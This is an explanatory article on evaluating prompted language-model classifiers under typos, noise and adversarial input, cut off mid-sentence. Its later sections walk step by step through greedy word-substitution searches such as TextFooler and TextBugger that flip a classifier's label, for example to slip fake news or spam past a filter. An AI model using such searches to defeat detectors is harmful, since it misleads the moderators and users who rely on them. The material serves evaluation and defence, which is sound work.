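# Measuring how well prompted language model classifiers withstand noisy and adversarial input

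## What the measurement is and what it answers

A prompted classifier is a language model that labels text by following a written instruction, without any training on the task. Voice assistants, support desks and moderation teams can use one to route requests or flag posts. Real input is seldom as clean as the text in a test set. People make typos, drift off topic and paste in stray links, and some of them benefit when the classifier gets the label wrong. To measure how well a classifier withstands noisy or adversarial input, an evaluator runs it on a set of items and on altered versions of the same items, then compares the results.

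### One classification from start to finish

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT on sentences from film reviews. Their prompt began "Please classify the following sentence into either positive or negative" and asked for only one of those two words. One sentence described the director Mr. Tsai as "a very oriignal artist in his medium". ChatGPT answered "positive". The evaluator reads the label from that answer, sees that it matches the correct one, and counts the item as right despite the typo.

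Another sentence, "holden caulfield did it better", had a meaningless web link added at the end. The correct label is negative. ChatGPT labeled it correctly, but text-davinci-003, a related OpenAI model, labeled it positive. The published example gives only the answers to the altered sentence, so we can't tell whether the link caused the error or text-davinci-003 would have mislabeled the clean sentence too.

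### The four parts of the system

A prompted classifier consists of an input, a prompt template, a model version with its settings, and a rule that reads a label from the output. The template is the fixed text around the input: the task description, the list of labels, the answer format and any worked examples. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, describe all four parts for 41 models with publicly downloadable parameters, which classified short requests by what the user wanted.

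| Part | Film reviews, Wang and colleagues | User requests, Ganesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One sentence from a review | One request, such as setting an alarm |
| Prompt template | A short instruction naming two labels | A role description, the full label list and an output instruction |
| Model and settings | ChatGPT, version of 13 February 2023 | 41 named models, temperature 0, at most 20 output tokens |
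| Reading rule | A one-word answer, with some outputs processed by hand | Lower-case the reply, strip articles and punctuation, require an exact match |

Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The limit on how many tokens a model can write can decide its score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, used all 20 of its allowed tokens on reasoning and never reached a label. It scored zero on MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests with 60 possible labels. A larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scored 68.6 percent under the same limit. Ganesh and colleagues rightly warn against taking the zero as a measure of the small model's ability to classify.

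The rule for reading a label from the model's reply matters in the same way. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) takes the label from the first generated token, whatever follows it. Requiring the whole reply to match the label exactly can give the same model a different accuracy.

An input-perturbation test changes the input and keeps everything else fixed. If T is the template, M the model with its settings, r the reading rule and x the input, the label is r(M(T, x)). The test compares this label with r(M(T, x′)), where x′ is the altered input. If the evaluator also edits the template between the two runs, or the provider updates the model, a difference between the labels can't be attributed to the altered input alone.

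Templates are broadly either zero-shot or few-shot. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the input. A few-shot prompt also includes a few examples with their correct labels, but the model's parameters do not change. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) write the zero-shot case as [P, x] and the few-shot case as [P, E, x], where P is the instruction, E the examples and x the input. P and E together form the template T. Their experiments used three examples drawn at random from the task's training set. Zero-shot and few-shot results should not be averaged together, so Ganesh and colleagues excluded from their zero-shot rankings the one dataset for which they supplied five examples.

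The label list is also part of the template. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions and has separate notation for altering only the question and altering only the answer choices. The labels of a prompted classifier correspond to those choices. Reordering or rewording the labels changes the template, even when every input stays the same.

### Accuracy before and after

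A perturbation is label-preserving if it leaves the correct label unchanged. Misspelling "original" in the review above preserves its label. Changing "very original" to "barely original" changes the correct label, so a classifier that still answered "positive" would be wrong. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark often known as HELM, tests both kinds of perturbation. Its invariance tests use changes that should not affect the answer, and its equivariance tests use changes of meaning that should. The equivariance tests depend on collections of edited items that exist for only a few datasets, because no general procedure produces such edits along with their new correct answers.

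Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test items that the classifier labels correctly. Perturbed accuracy is the share of the same items that it labels correctly after perturbation. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, in percentage points. The relative drop is the accuracy drop divided by clean accuracy.

Confusing absolute and relative drops can change which model looks better. On 500 clean requests from MASSIVE, Qwen2-7B-Instruct reached 71.8 percent, the highest of the models that Ganesh and colleagues tested, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 62.4 percent. The reported losses under random typos are 11.7 and 1.3 percentage points. Subtracting them gives 60.1 and 61.1 percent, which reverses the models' order. But accuracy on 500 requests can only change in steps of 0.2 points, so it can't drop by exactly 11.7 or 1.3 points. A net loss of 42 out of 359 correct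 answers is 11.7 percent, and 4 out of 312 is 1.3 percent, so the published figures look like relative drops mislabeled as percentage points. If so, Qwen2-7B-Instruct stays ahead under typos, at 63.4 percent against 61.6. Either way, the comparison uses a single random draw of typos, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence that one model handles typos better.

Some evaluations measure consistency instead of accuracy. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) scores a model on labelled datasets by the share of items on which its response stays the same after perturbation. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash each scored 99.36 percent, and the lowest score was 88.78 percent, for Mixtral 8×7B. An answer that is wrong both times still counts as consistent, so a classifier that replied "positive" to everything would score 100 percent. A milder form of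 this pattern appears in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), where Granite-Instruct 13B was among the most robust models tested but performed worse on average. A consistency score helps spot unstable labels, but someone choosing a classifier also needs to know how many of the stable labels are right.

### Three questions under the word "robustness"

The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays stable or correct when the input is perturbed or comes from a different distribution than the training data. This definition covers at least three questions, each of which informs a different decision.

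To measure how much accuracy the classifier loses, on average, under ordinary noise, the evaluator applies random changes to the input of the kinds that occur in practice. The result helps a team choose between models, decide whether a classifier is good enough for its real traffic, and judge whether putting a spelling corrector in front of it would be worthwhile.

Adversarial tests measure how much worse a classifier performs when someone deliberately changes its input to cause errors. The evaluator or an algorithm searches for changes that flip the label. The results help in deciding whether to rely on the classifier where someone could benefit from a wrong label. Wang and colleagues give the example of fake-news detection, where a malicious user alters a post to get it past the detector.

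A team that has checked its classifier on appliance reviews may want to know how much worse it performs on text from a new source, such as hotel reviews. Measuring this requires freshly labelled hotel reviews. Input-perturbation testing can measure the effects of ordinary noise and chosen changes, but not this loss, because the hotel reviews have no clean originals to compare them with.

Noise and deliberately chosen changes can involve the same typos. For an item x and a set C of permitted changes, a noise test estimates the probability that a change drawn at random from C produces a wrong label, while an adversarial test checks whether any change in C does. If one typo in ten thousand makes the label wrong, the noise test will almost never detect it, but a thorough search will find it and count the item as a failure.

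*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) includes both tests, on different models. Random typos and mixed noise lowered the accuracy of Jev 1.13, a model accessed through its provider's service, by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. The other model, Laya, was also tested with a greedy typo search on 200 items per language, which found that a few typos could flip even confident decisions. The search was not run on Jev, so Jev's small losses under random noise do not show how well it would handle typos chosen to mislead it, or whether it would handle them better than Laya.

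Cost helps to explain why published results cover noise more than adversarial input. The measurements on Jev took 19,000 calls and cost 31 US cents. An adversarial search has to query the model repeatedly, adapting each attempt to the last result, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* left adversarial testing out for that reason. Instead, it applied a fixed set of changes to each item and recorded the worst result. That is stricter than an average, but it gives little indication of how a model would withstand an opponent who can keep trying.

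The headings in published work don't reliably show which question an evaluation answers, so a reader has to look at how the evaluators produced the altered text. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) groups typos and text from new sources under "natural perturbations". Wang and colleagues put typos under adversarial robustness because their altered items came from an adversarial benchmark. *DecodingTrust* (2023) keeps separate scores for adversarial inputs, text from other distributions, and misleading worked examples in the prompt.

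### Perturbing the input and perturbing the instruction

Putting the same kinds of typo into the instruction instead of the input measures how well the classifier withstands changes to its instruction. Zhu and colleagues took attack methods that earlier researchers had built for altering individual samples and applied them to the prompt. Two methods that replace words cut performance by an average of 31 and 33 percent of its original level across 13 datasets. Zero-shot prompts lost 33 to 34 percent and few-shot prompts 21 percent.

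These losses are large, but an evaluator can infer almost nothing from them about typos in a customer's message. They also don't measure the effect of an average slip in an instruction, because the attack formally aims to find the change that does the most damage over the whole dataset. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless present the altered prompts as stand-ins for mistakes that users make.

They also argue that a damaged prompt matters more than a damaged sample, because one prompt serves many samples. That is a fair point for someone who types new instructions into a chatbot every day. But an organisation running a classifier writes the template once, and can proofread it and test it on labelled items before leaving it unchanged. The inputs keep arriving from people the organisation does not control. Instruction perturbation is therefore mainly a way for it to compare candidate templates, and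 input perturbation is the test that resembles daily use.

The word "input" adds to the confusion. Zhu and colleagues use it for the instruction and the sample together. *Brittlebench* (2026) groups its perturbations by the change they make to the "input prompt". It reports that typos and spacing changes lower accuracy by several points even in the largest models it covers, and that commercial frontier models are similarly susceptible. Before applying such a figure to a classifier with a fixed template, a reader should find out which words in the prompt changed.

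Attempts to make a model produce forbidden content, such as instructions for a weapon, are also a separate matter. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the model gives an item the wrong label, even though the label itself, such as "positive", is permissible text. A model that refuses every dangerous request can still mislabel a review because of a stray link.

### From fine-tuned models to prompted ones

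Researchers first built most of these tests for models such as BERT, which developers fine-tune by training them further on labelled examples of one task. Researchers began testing prompted models in late 2022. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) compared GPT-3, given examples in its prompt, with fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, and found GPT-3 more robust to perturbations and changes of domain. As the practice spread in 2023, Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT items from AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark of altered test sentences. ChatGPT did better than every comparison model but still had a reported failure rate of 39.9 percent on 148 film-review sentences.

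Tests designed for fine-tuned classifiers did not always suit prompted models. A fine-tuned classifier has a known training set, so "in distribution" means "like the training set". ChatGPT's training data was not public, so Wang and colleagues used datasets released in 2022, after the reported end of that data. They conceded that even these might not be new to the model, because product reviews and medical questions are so common online. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* measured distance from the examples in the prompt, which is impossible when the prompt has none. Unknown training data also complicates noise tests. If a model saw the clean test items during training, its clean accuracy may be inflated, and part of the accuracy drop under noise may occur because the noise changes wording the model had already seen.

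Prompting also changed the form of the answers. A fine-tuned classifier can return only the labels it has, but a prompted one writes text that may contain an explanation, a label outside the list or no label at all. Wang and colleagues therefore processed the answers manually, and they noted that generative models, which can use any words, may be at a disadvantage against models with a fixed set of outputs.

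Finally, many prompted models run on a provider's computers, under the provider's terms. ChatGPT had no programming interface when Wang and colleagues tested it, which limited their study to 2,089 examples. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* lists nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose platforms did not let the evaluators set the temperature to 0. Such a model may answer the same clean item differently on two runs, so if the label changes after a typo is added, the typo may not be the cause. The provider can also replace the model. Wang and colleagues warned that updates after the February version might change their results. Repeating a measurement requires a snapshot, which is a model version with a fixed name, and the provider must still offer it.

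## Simulating noisy input

Evaluators rarely have a large set of messy messages with correct labels, so they usually test how a classifier handles ordinary noise with a noise generator, a short program that inserts errors into clean, labelled text at a chosen rate. The measured drop in accuracy depends heavily on how the program chooses those errors.

### How a typo generator works

Most typo generators use four edits: replacing a letter, inserting one, deleting one, or swapping two neighbouring letters. The simplest generators draw letters at random, so an *o* can become any other letter. Others choose letters from nearby keys, because a finger that misses *o* tends to land on *i* or *p*.

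Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a keyboard-based generator called MULTYPO for 12 languages. It works through a text as follows:

1. It multiplies the number of words by the chosen rate and rounds the result, which gives the number of typos to insert.
2. It picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. A 12-letter word is therefore twice as likely to get a typo as a 3-letter one.
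3. It picks a position in the word. It never picks the first letter, and the weight of the other letters rises from 0.1 for the second to 0.2 for the last.
4. It picks an edit: insertion with a probability of 15.25 percent, and replacement, deletion and swapping with 28.25 percent each.
5. It applies the edit, checks that the word has really changed, halves that word's chance of getting another typo, and returns to step 2 until it has inserted enough.

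A new letter comes from the key directly to the left or right of the intended one. Two letters swap places only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. Numbers written as digits or words stay unchanged because the researchers wanted to measure the effect of typos, not of altered quantities.

Under these rules, a ten-word complaint might look like this:

| Typo rate | Text |
|---|---|
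| 0 percent | The battery died after two days and support never answered. |
| 10 percent | The battery died after two days and suppirt never answered. |
| 40 percent | The battry died after two days and suppirt nevber asnwered. |
| 70 percent | The battry deid afyer two dyas and suppirt nevber asnwered. |

Papers express the noise rate in different units. MULTYPO counts typos per word, and Kodavali and Singh set the share of words to alter. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) replaces each character with a fixed probability. At 10 percent per character, a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so about 41 percent of such words are damaged. The same 10 percent rate can therefore damage about four times as many words in one paper as in another.

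A generator can also change a text without inserting any errors. Tao and colleagues noticed that their word-deletion program also tidied the spacing, which made the noise seem to harm some models more than it did. They solved this by comparing the noisy text with a clean version that had the same tidied spacing. Running the generator at a rate of zero is an easy way to get such a version.

### Why one wrong letter can matter so much

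A tokenizer converts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model receives these tokens instead of letters. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelled word usually has no token of its own, so the tokenizer builds it from others. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to age. The model can recover the intended word only if it has learned to link the fragments to it, or if the rest of the sentence makes the word clear. Variants of a single word can involve many tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) counts 22 different GPT-4 tokens in a short list of variants of "strawberry".

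Tao and colleagues measured how many tokens change when text is corrupted, using five families of tokenizer. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. To test whether these token changes cause the damage, they used the same recipe to train one model that reads single characters and three that use ordinary tokenizers. When 10 percent of the characters were randomly replaced, the character-based model kept 70 percent of its clean score on a sentence-similarity task, and the others kept 49 to 55 percent. When words were deleted instead, all four kept 85 to 90 percent. This is good evidence that tokenization is a cause, although the models tested turn sentences into numerical vectors and are not prompted classifiers.

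Other evidence is weaker. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), language models generally did worse when the tokenizer split at least one word in the input. But tokenizers tend to split rare words, and texts with rare words may be harder anyway. Unusual tokens also do limited harm when the spelling is correct. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct correct Chinese text split into unusual character-level tokens, and its performance on two tasks fell by only about 3 percent. A typo changes the tokens but also removes or corrupts part of the spelling.

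Because models use different tokenizers, the same typos can affect them differently, so results from one model may not hold for another. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenizers with many whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable, since one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tao and colleagues tested 18 language models and found that their responses varied more than twice as much under character noise as under word deletion. They measured shifts in the models' next-token probabilities, which can be large without changing the label.

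### Other kinds of noise

Typing slips are only one source of messy text. The same complaint can go wrong in several other ways:

| Kind of noise | Typical rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter case and punctuation | Use lower case, remove punctuation | the battery died after two days and support never answered |
| Spacing | Delete some spaces | The batterydied after two days andsupport never answered. |
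| Word order | Swap neighbouring words | The battery after died two days and support never answered. |
| Missing words | Delete words at random | The battery died after days and support answered. |
| Scanning | Swap characters that look alike | The battery died after tw0 days and supp0rt never answered. |
| Speech recognition | Swap words that sound alike | The battery dyed after too days and support never answered. |

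Deleting a word such as "never" can reverse part of a complaint's meaning, so the labels need to be checked after a program drops words. A typo generator can't easily imitate speech-recognition errors, because the wrong words are spelled correctly. Having a speech synthesiser read the items aloud and a speech recogniser transcribe them produces more realistic errors.

Some of these kinds of noise do more damage than others. In the intent-classification tests by Ganesh and colleagues, lowercasing the text had no measurable effect, removing punctuation had almost none, swapping words lowered scores by about 2.2 percentage points, and typos did the most harm. The damage also depends on the kind of typo. When Kodavali and Singh altered half the words in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the 12 models they tested lost an average of 6.1 points from wrong letters, 5.4 from missing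 letters and 2.7 from doubled letters.

Keyboard rules built for English do not suit every writing system. People who write Chinese often type the sound of a word and then choose the characters from a list, so they may pick the wrong characters without mistyping anything. MULTYPO excludes Chinese for this reason. People type Japanese in a similar way, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) tests both these selection errors and ordinary typos.

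### Synthetic errors and real ones

Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. MULTYPO, which follows keyboard rules, had altered half of the sentences, and a generator that made the same four kinds of edit without those rules had altered the rest. On average, English readers found 10 of the 15 MULTYPO sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the other 15. MULTYPO did significantly better in every language except Arabic. However, English readers still rejected a third of its sentences, and readers can't judge from 30 sentences whether MULTYPO makes each kind of typo as often as people do.

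They also compared MULTYPO with real human errors. They took pairs of wrong and corrected words from Wikipedia's edit history, inserted the wrong ones into test items, and tested Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, on five tasks in four languages. The table gives its scores on two of these tasks. XNLI involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and MGSM contains school-level maths problems.

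| Source of typos | XNLI at 10, 40 and 70 percent | MGSM at 10, 40 and 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 56.25, 48.83, 40.67 | 46.90, 26.00, 12.00 |
| Wikipedia errors | 57.65, 50.20, 38.80 | 53.30, 36.20, 16.40 |
| MULTYPO | 55.83, 49.30, 43.20 | 53.80, 42.70, 38.80 |

In Zhao and colleagues' results, MULTYPO left the model with the highest score of the three methods in 12 of the 15 comparisons across all five tasks. This contradicts their conclusion that its effect generally lies between those of the other two. On maths at the highest rate, the model scored more than twice as well with MULTYPO's typos as with the Wikipedia errors. Part of the gap may come from the Wikipedia data, which sometimes replaces one correct word with another that has a different meaning. MULTYPO also leaves numbers unchanged, and if the other two methods altered them, maths scores would suffer in particular.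 In any case, an evaluator should not assume that a keyboard-based generator shows the full effect of real errors.

The advantages of synthetic noise are mainly practical. The evaluator sets the error rate, can apply the generator to any labelled dataset, and always has the clean original for comparison. Collected errors have a realistic mix, including mistakes that no one thought to program. But they reflect the people who made them, and Wikipedia editors make different mistakes from customers typing on phones. MULTYPO doesn't cover phone typing either, since it imitates only physical keyboards without autocorrect. A team that already has real traffic can combine the two approaches by counting the errors in a few hundred of its own messages and setting the generator's error mix and rate to match.

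### Why one rate is not enough

Testing at a single noise rate can hide how differently two models behave, as three of the models that Kodavali and Singh tested on MMLU show. The figures are accuracy in percent, by share of words with typos.

| Model | Clean | 10 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 68.65 | 65.89 | 61.99 | 58.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.02 | 66.22 | 63.41 | 60.89 |
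| Gemma-7B | 61.75 | 60.95 | 59.42 | 58.33 |

Phi scores almost 7 points higher than Gemma on clean questions and about 5 points higher at a 10 percent perturbation rate, so a test at that rate alone would make Phi look like the easy choice. At 50 percent, Gemma scores 0.3 points higher, but this gap is too small to rank it above Phi because results also vary with the perturbation seed. Phi does, however, clearly lose accuracy faster as the rate rises.

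Tao and colleagues measured noise at 13 levels from 0 to 50 percent and summarised the results with a curve. If q(ε) is the score at noise rate ε, the curve is

q(ε) / q(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A).

A larger k means the score falls faster at first, and 1 − A is the share of the clean score that remains however much noise the evaluator adds. A classifier's curve would usually flatten near the accuracy of guessing. With only three or four noise rates, plotting the points is better than fitting a curve to them.

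Testing at several noise rates also helps in judging a remedy, because testing only a low rate can miss most of the benefit. Tao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra training on noisy text, which improved its accuracy on film reviews by 5 percent at a noise rate of 10 percent and by 19 percent at a rate of 30 percent.

Low typo rates matter most for measuring everyday performance. Readers in the MULTYPO study found sentences less natural as the typo rate rose, so a result at 70 percent is a poor guide to performance on the average customer's messages. A sensible set of rates includes zero, the rate in the team's own messages, and at least two higher rates for the worst messages the team expects.

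### Typos in twelve languages

The main experiment by Zhao and colleagues tested 18 openly available models from three families: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, and OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English. Nine were base models, and the other nine were the same models further trained to follow instructions. Besides XNLI and MGSM, the tasks were reading comprehension, exam questions and translation. The typo rates were 0, 10, 40 and 70 percent.

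The task instructions stayed clean, but the three worked examples normally included in the prompts also received typos, so part of the template changed along with the input. This probably made little difference, because for Gemma and Qwen, the two multilingual families, the accuracy drop was nearly the same without examples.

Typos lowered scores in all three model families. At a typo rate of 10 percent, Qwen's reading-comprehension score fell from just over 50 to about 45. Instruction-tuned models started from higher scores but often lost at least as many points as the base models. Larger models were not always more robust. The table shows relative drops at a typo rate of 10 percent, averaged over tasks and languages.

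| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9 percent | 5.7 percent | 3.7 percent |
| OLMo | 9.5 percent | 7.9 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Qwen | 5.7 percent | 8.2 percent | 5.7 percent |

Language made a larger difference than these averages show. At the same noise rate, Qwen lost 5.6 percent of its score in English and 17.5 percent in Bengali, and OLMo lost 3.0 percent in English and 15.8 percent in Russian. A team that serves customers in several languages therefore can't rely on an English test alone.

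The most encouraging results for classifiers are on XNLI, the only one of the five tasks that requires a label from a fixed set of categories. Qwen's XNLI score hardly changed at a typo rate of 10 percent, and OLMo's dropped by less than 10 points even at 70 percent. Qwen's score on the maths problems fell from about 40 to about 27 at the highest typo rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can often infer the meaning of a noisy text well enough to classify it, but that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning.

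This may be because a few intact words can be enough to show that two sentences contradict each other, while a model can go wrong at any step of a maths problem. But XNLI scores also have much less room to fall, because a model that guesses among the three labels is right about a third of the time, while guessing the answer to an open maths problem almost never works.

Raising MULTYPO's typo rate from 10 to 70 percent lowered Gemma-3-4b-it's XNLI score from 55.83 to 43.20 and its maths score from 53.80 to 38.80. Maths lost slightly more points, but XNLI fell from 22.5 points above guessing to 9.9, losing 56 percent of its advantage over guessing, while maths lost 28 percent. For this model and this generator, classification therefore held up worse than maths once guessing is taken into account. With random letters instead, maths held up worse, losing 74 percent compared with 68 percent for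 XNLI.

The output limits also differed, at 5 tokens for an XNLI label and 200 for a maths solution. If typos led to longer solutions, the limit may have cut some off before the answer. The finding is therefore good evidence that light typos do little harm to this kind of classification, but weak evidence that classification withstands heavy noise better than reasoning does.

Guessing also distorts some of Kodavali and Singh's results. They describe Gemma-2-2B as robust on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam set with up to ten choices per question, because typos raised its score from 7.35 to 22.17 percent. But guessing among ten choices gives about 10 percent. The lower clean score suggests that something went wrong in the clean run, perhaps in the format of the answers, so the rise can't be used to judge robustness.

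### Why published results disagree

In an earlier study, *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) were much more optimistic, concluding that language models are quite robust to common noise. They applied up to five kinds of change to each text, including scanning errors, keyboard slips and deleted words. They then measured the similarity between numerical vectors representing the clean and noisy texts, but did not test whether a model still gave the right label. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the similarity for essays by language learners and native speakers fell from 98 percent after one kind of change to 91 percent after five. BERT, a much older model, did just as well, while Llama 3 fell from 50 to 32 percent.

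This is weak support for the conclusion. A similarity of 91 percent means little unless we know what similarity score the model gives two unrelated texts. The changes also included swapping words for their opposites, which often changes the correct label, so a nearly unchanged vector is not evidence of robustness in those cases. The noise was also limited, because each change affected at most ten words and the researchers discarded texts that had changed too much. The study is still useful as an early catalogue of noise types, but a team can't use it to estimate how much accuracy its classifier will lose.

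In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) measured accuracy but used no typos. They gave four small models 100 items from each of three datasets: biomedical questions, medical exam questions, and tweets to classify by their attitude to COVID-19 vaccines. Replacing medical terms with everyday words lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average. Adding a false health claim lowered it by 7.2 points, even though the claim came with a note that it lacked support. All four models correctly labelled a tweet welcoming news about a vaccine until the researchers added a claim that natural immunity is always better.

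On the tweets alone, everyday wording changed accuracy by 2 points at most, while false claims lowered it by 3 to 19 points, depending on the model. With 100 tweets, a change of one or two points is only one or two tweets. Zhao and Yang say that the confidence intervals with and without false claims do not overlap, but in their table this is true only of Mistral-7B. The large drops still suggest that correctly spelled additions can lower accuracy more than everyday wording does.

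The remaining two studies measured accuracy under typos, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from the languages they tested. On the English-language MMLU, the models tested by Kodavali and Singh lost an average of 1.6 points at a typo rate of 10 percent, a relative drop of about 2.7 percent. In English, Zhao and colleagues found relative drops of 5.6 percent for Qwen and 3.0 percent for OLMo, and a gain of 2.0 percent for Gemma. These results are close, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

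The loss also depends on the noise rate and the model. On the same MMLU questions, raising the share of altered words from 10 to 50 percent increased the average loss from 1.6 to 6.1 points. At 50 percent, the loss ranged from 3.4 points for Gemma-7B to 10.6 for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. A published figure is a poor guide for a team unless the language, noise rate and model are all close to the team's own.

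### Tests on newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or 2025, and published typo tests of models from 2026 are scarce. One exception is *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026). Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, but people type the letters one at a time, so a slip can turn one valid syllable into another or leave a stray letter outside its block. Lee and Lee altered 5 to 25 percent of the syllables in 35,030 exam questions and left the answer choices clean.

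Accuracy fell steadily as the noise rate rose. At the highest rate, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a Korean-English model, lost 10.0 points and Qwen3-4B lost 7.0. Missing spaces had almost no effect. Lee and Lee report the same pattern for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a 2026 model, so the test is worth running on recent models too.

Correcting the text first did not reliably help. Lee and Lee ran some of the damaged questions through KoGEC, a program that corrects Korean grammar and spelling. It repaired some simple errors and left others untouched. It also rewrote a badly damaged question about accounting information as a fluent one about information in general.

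## Finding inputs that cause errors

An adversarial search, unlike a noise generator, uses the classifier's answers to choose each change to the input. It continues until the label is wrong or the evaluator's budget runs out.

### How a search works

Suppose a classifier labels the film review "The plot is foolish and the ending feels rushed" as negative, with a probability of 0.94. A typical search would proceed as follows, here with invented probabilities:

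1. It deletes each word in turn and records the probability of "negative". Without "foolish" the figure is 0.61, without "rushed" 0.78 and without "plot" 0.93, so "foolish" matters most and "rushed" comes next.
2. It proposes replacements for "foolish", such as "silly", "unwise" and "brilliant".
3. It discards replacements that break a constraint, usually a minimum similarity in meaning. "Brilliant" should fail here.
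4. It sends the remaining versions to the classifier. "Unwise" gives the lowest probability, 0.58. The label is still negative, so the search keeps this change and moves on to "rushed".
5. Replacing "rushed" with "hurried" lowers the probability to 0.44, and the label becomes positive. The search stops with "The plot is unwise and the ending feels hurried", which a person would still call negative.

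The importance of a word w in a text x with the correct label y is p(y | x) − p(y | x without w). The search stops without success when it runs out of words to try or reaches the evaluator's query limit.

This kind of search is greedy, meaning it settles each word before moving to the next and never goes back. It can therefore miss two changes that look harmless separately but flip the label together.

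### Three published attacks

Much of the later work builds on three attacks, all designed for models trained on the task. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combined misspellings with word swaps. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces words only with synonyms. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) took replacements from the predictions of BERT, a language model that can suggest words that fit the context.

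| | TextBugger | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Classifies each sentence alone, then deletes words from the most telling sentences | Deletes each word in turn | Masks each word in turn |
| Replacements | Four kinds of misspelling, or one of the 5 nearest words in a table of word vectors | Up to 50 synonyms from word vectors built for finding synonyms | The words BERT rates most likely at that position |
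| Constraints | Sentence similarity of at least 0.8 | Same part of speech, word similarity of at least 0.7, and a minimum sentence similarity | No function words such as "the", no opposites in sentiment tasks, and a similarity filter |
| If nothing flips the label | Keeps the change that lowers the correct label's probability most | Same | Same |

For "foolish", TextBugger would try "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". The misspellings worked well against older classifiers because those classifiers had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as unknown. A prompted model receives unfamiliar tokens instead, so it may still recover the word.

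All three attacks measure sentence similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each sentence into a vector, and count two sentences as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Similarity is a rough proxy for whether a change preserves the label. In some word-vector tables, "worst" and "better" are close neighbours because they appear in similar contexts. BERT also suggests opposites, so BERT-Attack removes them with a dictionary.

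Relaxing a constraint on the search makes any classifier look worse. With the sentence check, TextFooler replaced "expressive" in "their computer animated faces are very expressive" with "affective", but without it, TextFooler used "diction", which makes no sense there. Dropping the check also lowered a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy under attack on film-review sentences from 11.5 to 6.2 percent, although the classifier itself had not changed. Published results are therefore comparable only if the searches used the same constraints.

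An altered text can also be similar to the original but useless to an attacker. *ReinforceBug* (2021) reports that TextBugger altered 97.67 percent of the web links in a set of tweets. A spammer gains nothing from getting a message past a filter if its link no longer works, so counting such cases as successful attacks overstates the danger.

### Random changes against chosen ones

Jin and colleagues measured how much the ranking step contributes by running TextFooler on a fine-tuned BERT twice, first with the ranking step and then with randomly chosen words to replace. They kept the share of changed words and the replacement step the same.

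| Accuracy in percent | Film reviews | News topics | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.0 | 94.2 | 89.4 |
| After changes to random words | 68.3 | 80.8 | 59.2 |
| After changes to top-ranked words | 11.5 | 12.5 | 4.0 |

Even the middle row is harsher than ordinary noise, because the search still chose the most damaging synonym for each word. TextBugger includes a comparison that is closer to a noise test. When Li and colleagues altered a random 10 percent of the words in long film reviews, they fooled an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, 0.8 percent of the time. The TextBugger attack altered 6.9 percent of the words and fooled it 86.7 percent of the time, but it could use the network's gradients to find the important words.

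Accuracy after a search therefore estimates how many items a person with the same tools and access, and enough patience, could get mislabelled. A low accuracy does not mean that the classifier will often mislabel ordinary messages.

### Why the result is only an upper bound

Let C(x) be all the permitted, label-preserving versions of an item x, including x itself. Worst-case accuracy is the share of items for which the classifier labels every version in C(x) correctly. A search tries only some of those versions. An item that survives it may still fail on a version the search never reached, so

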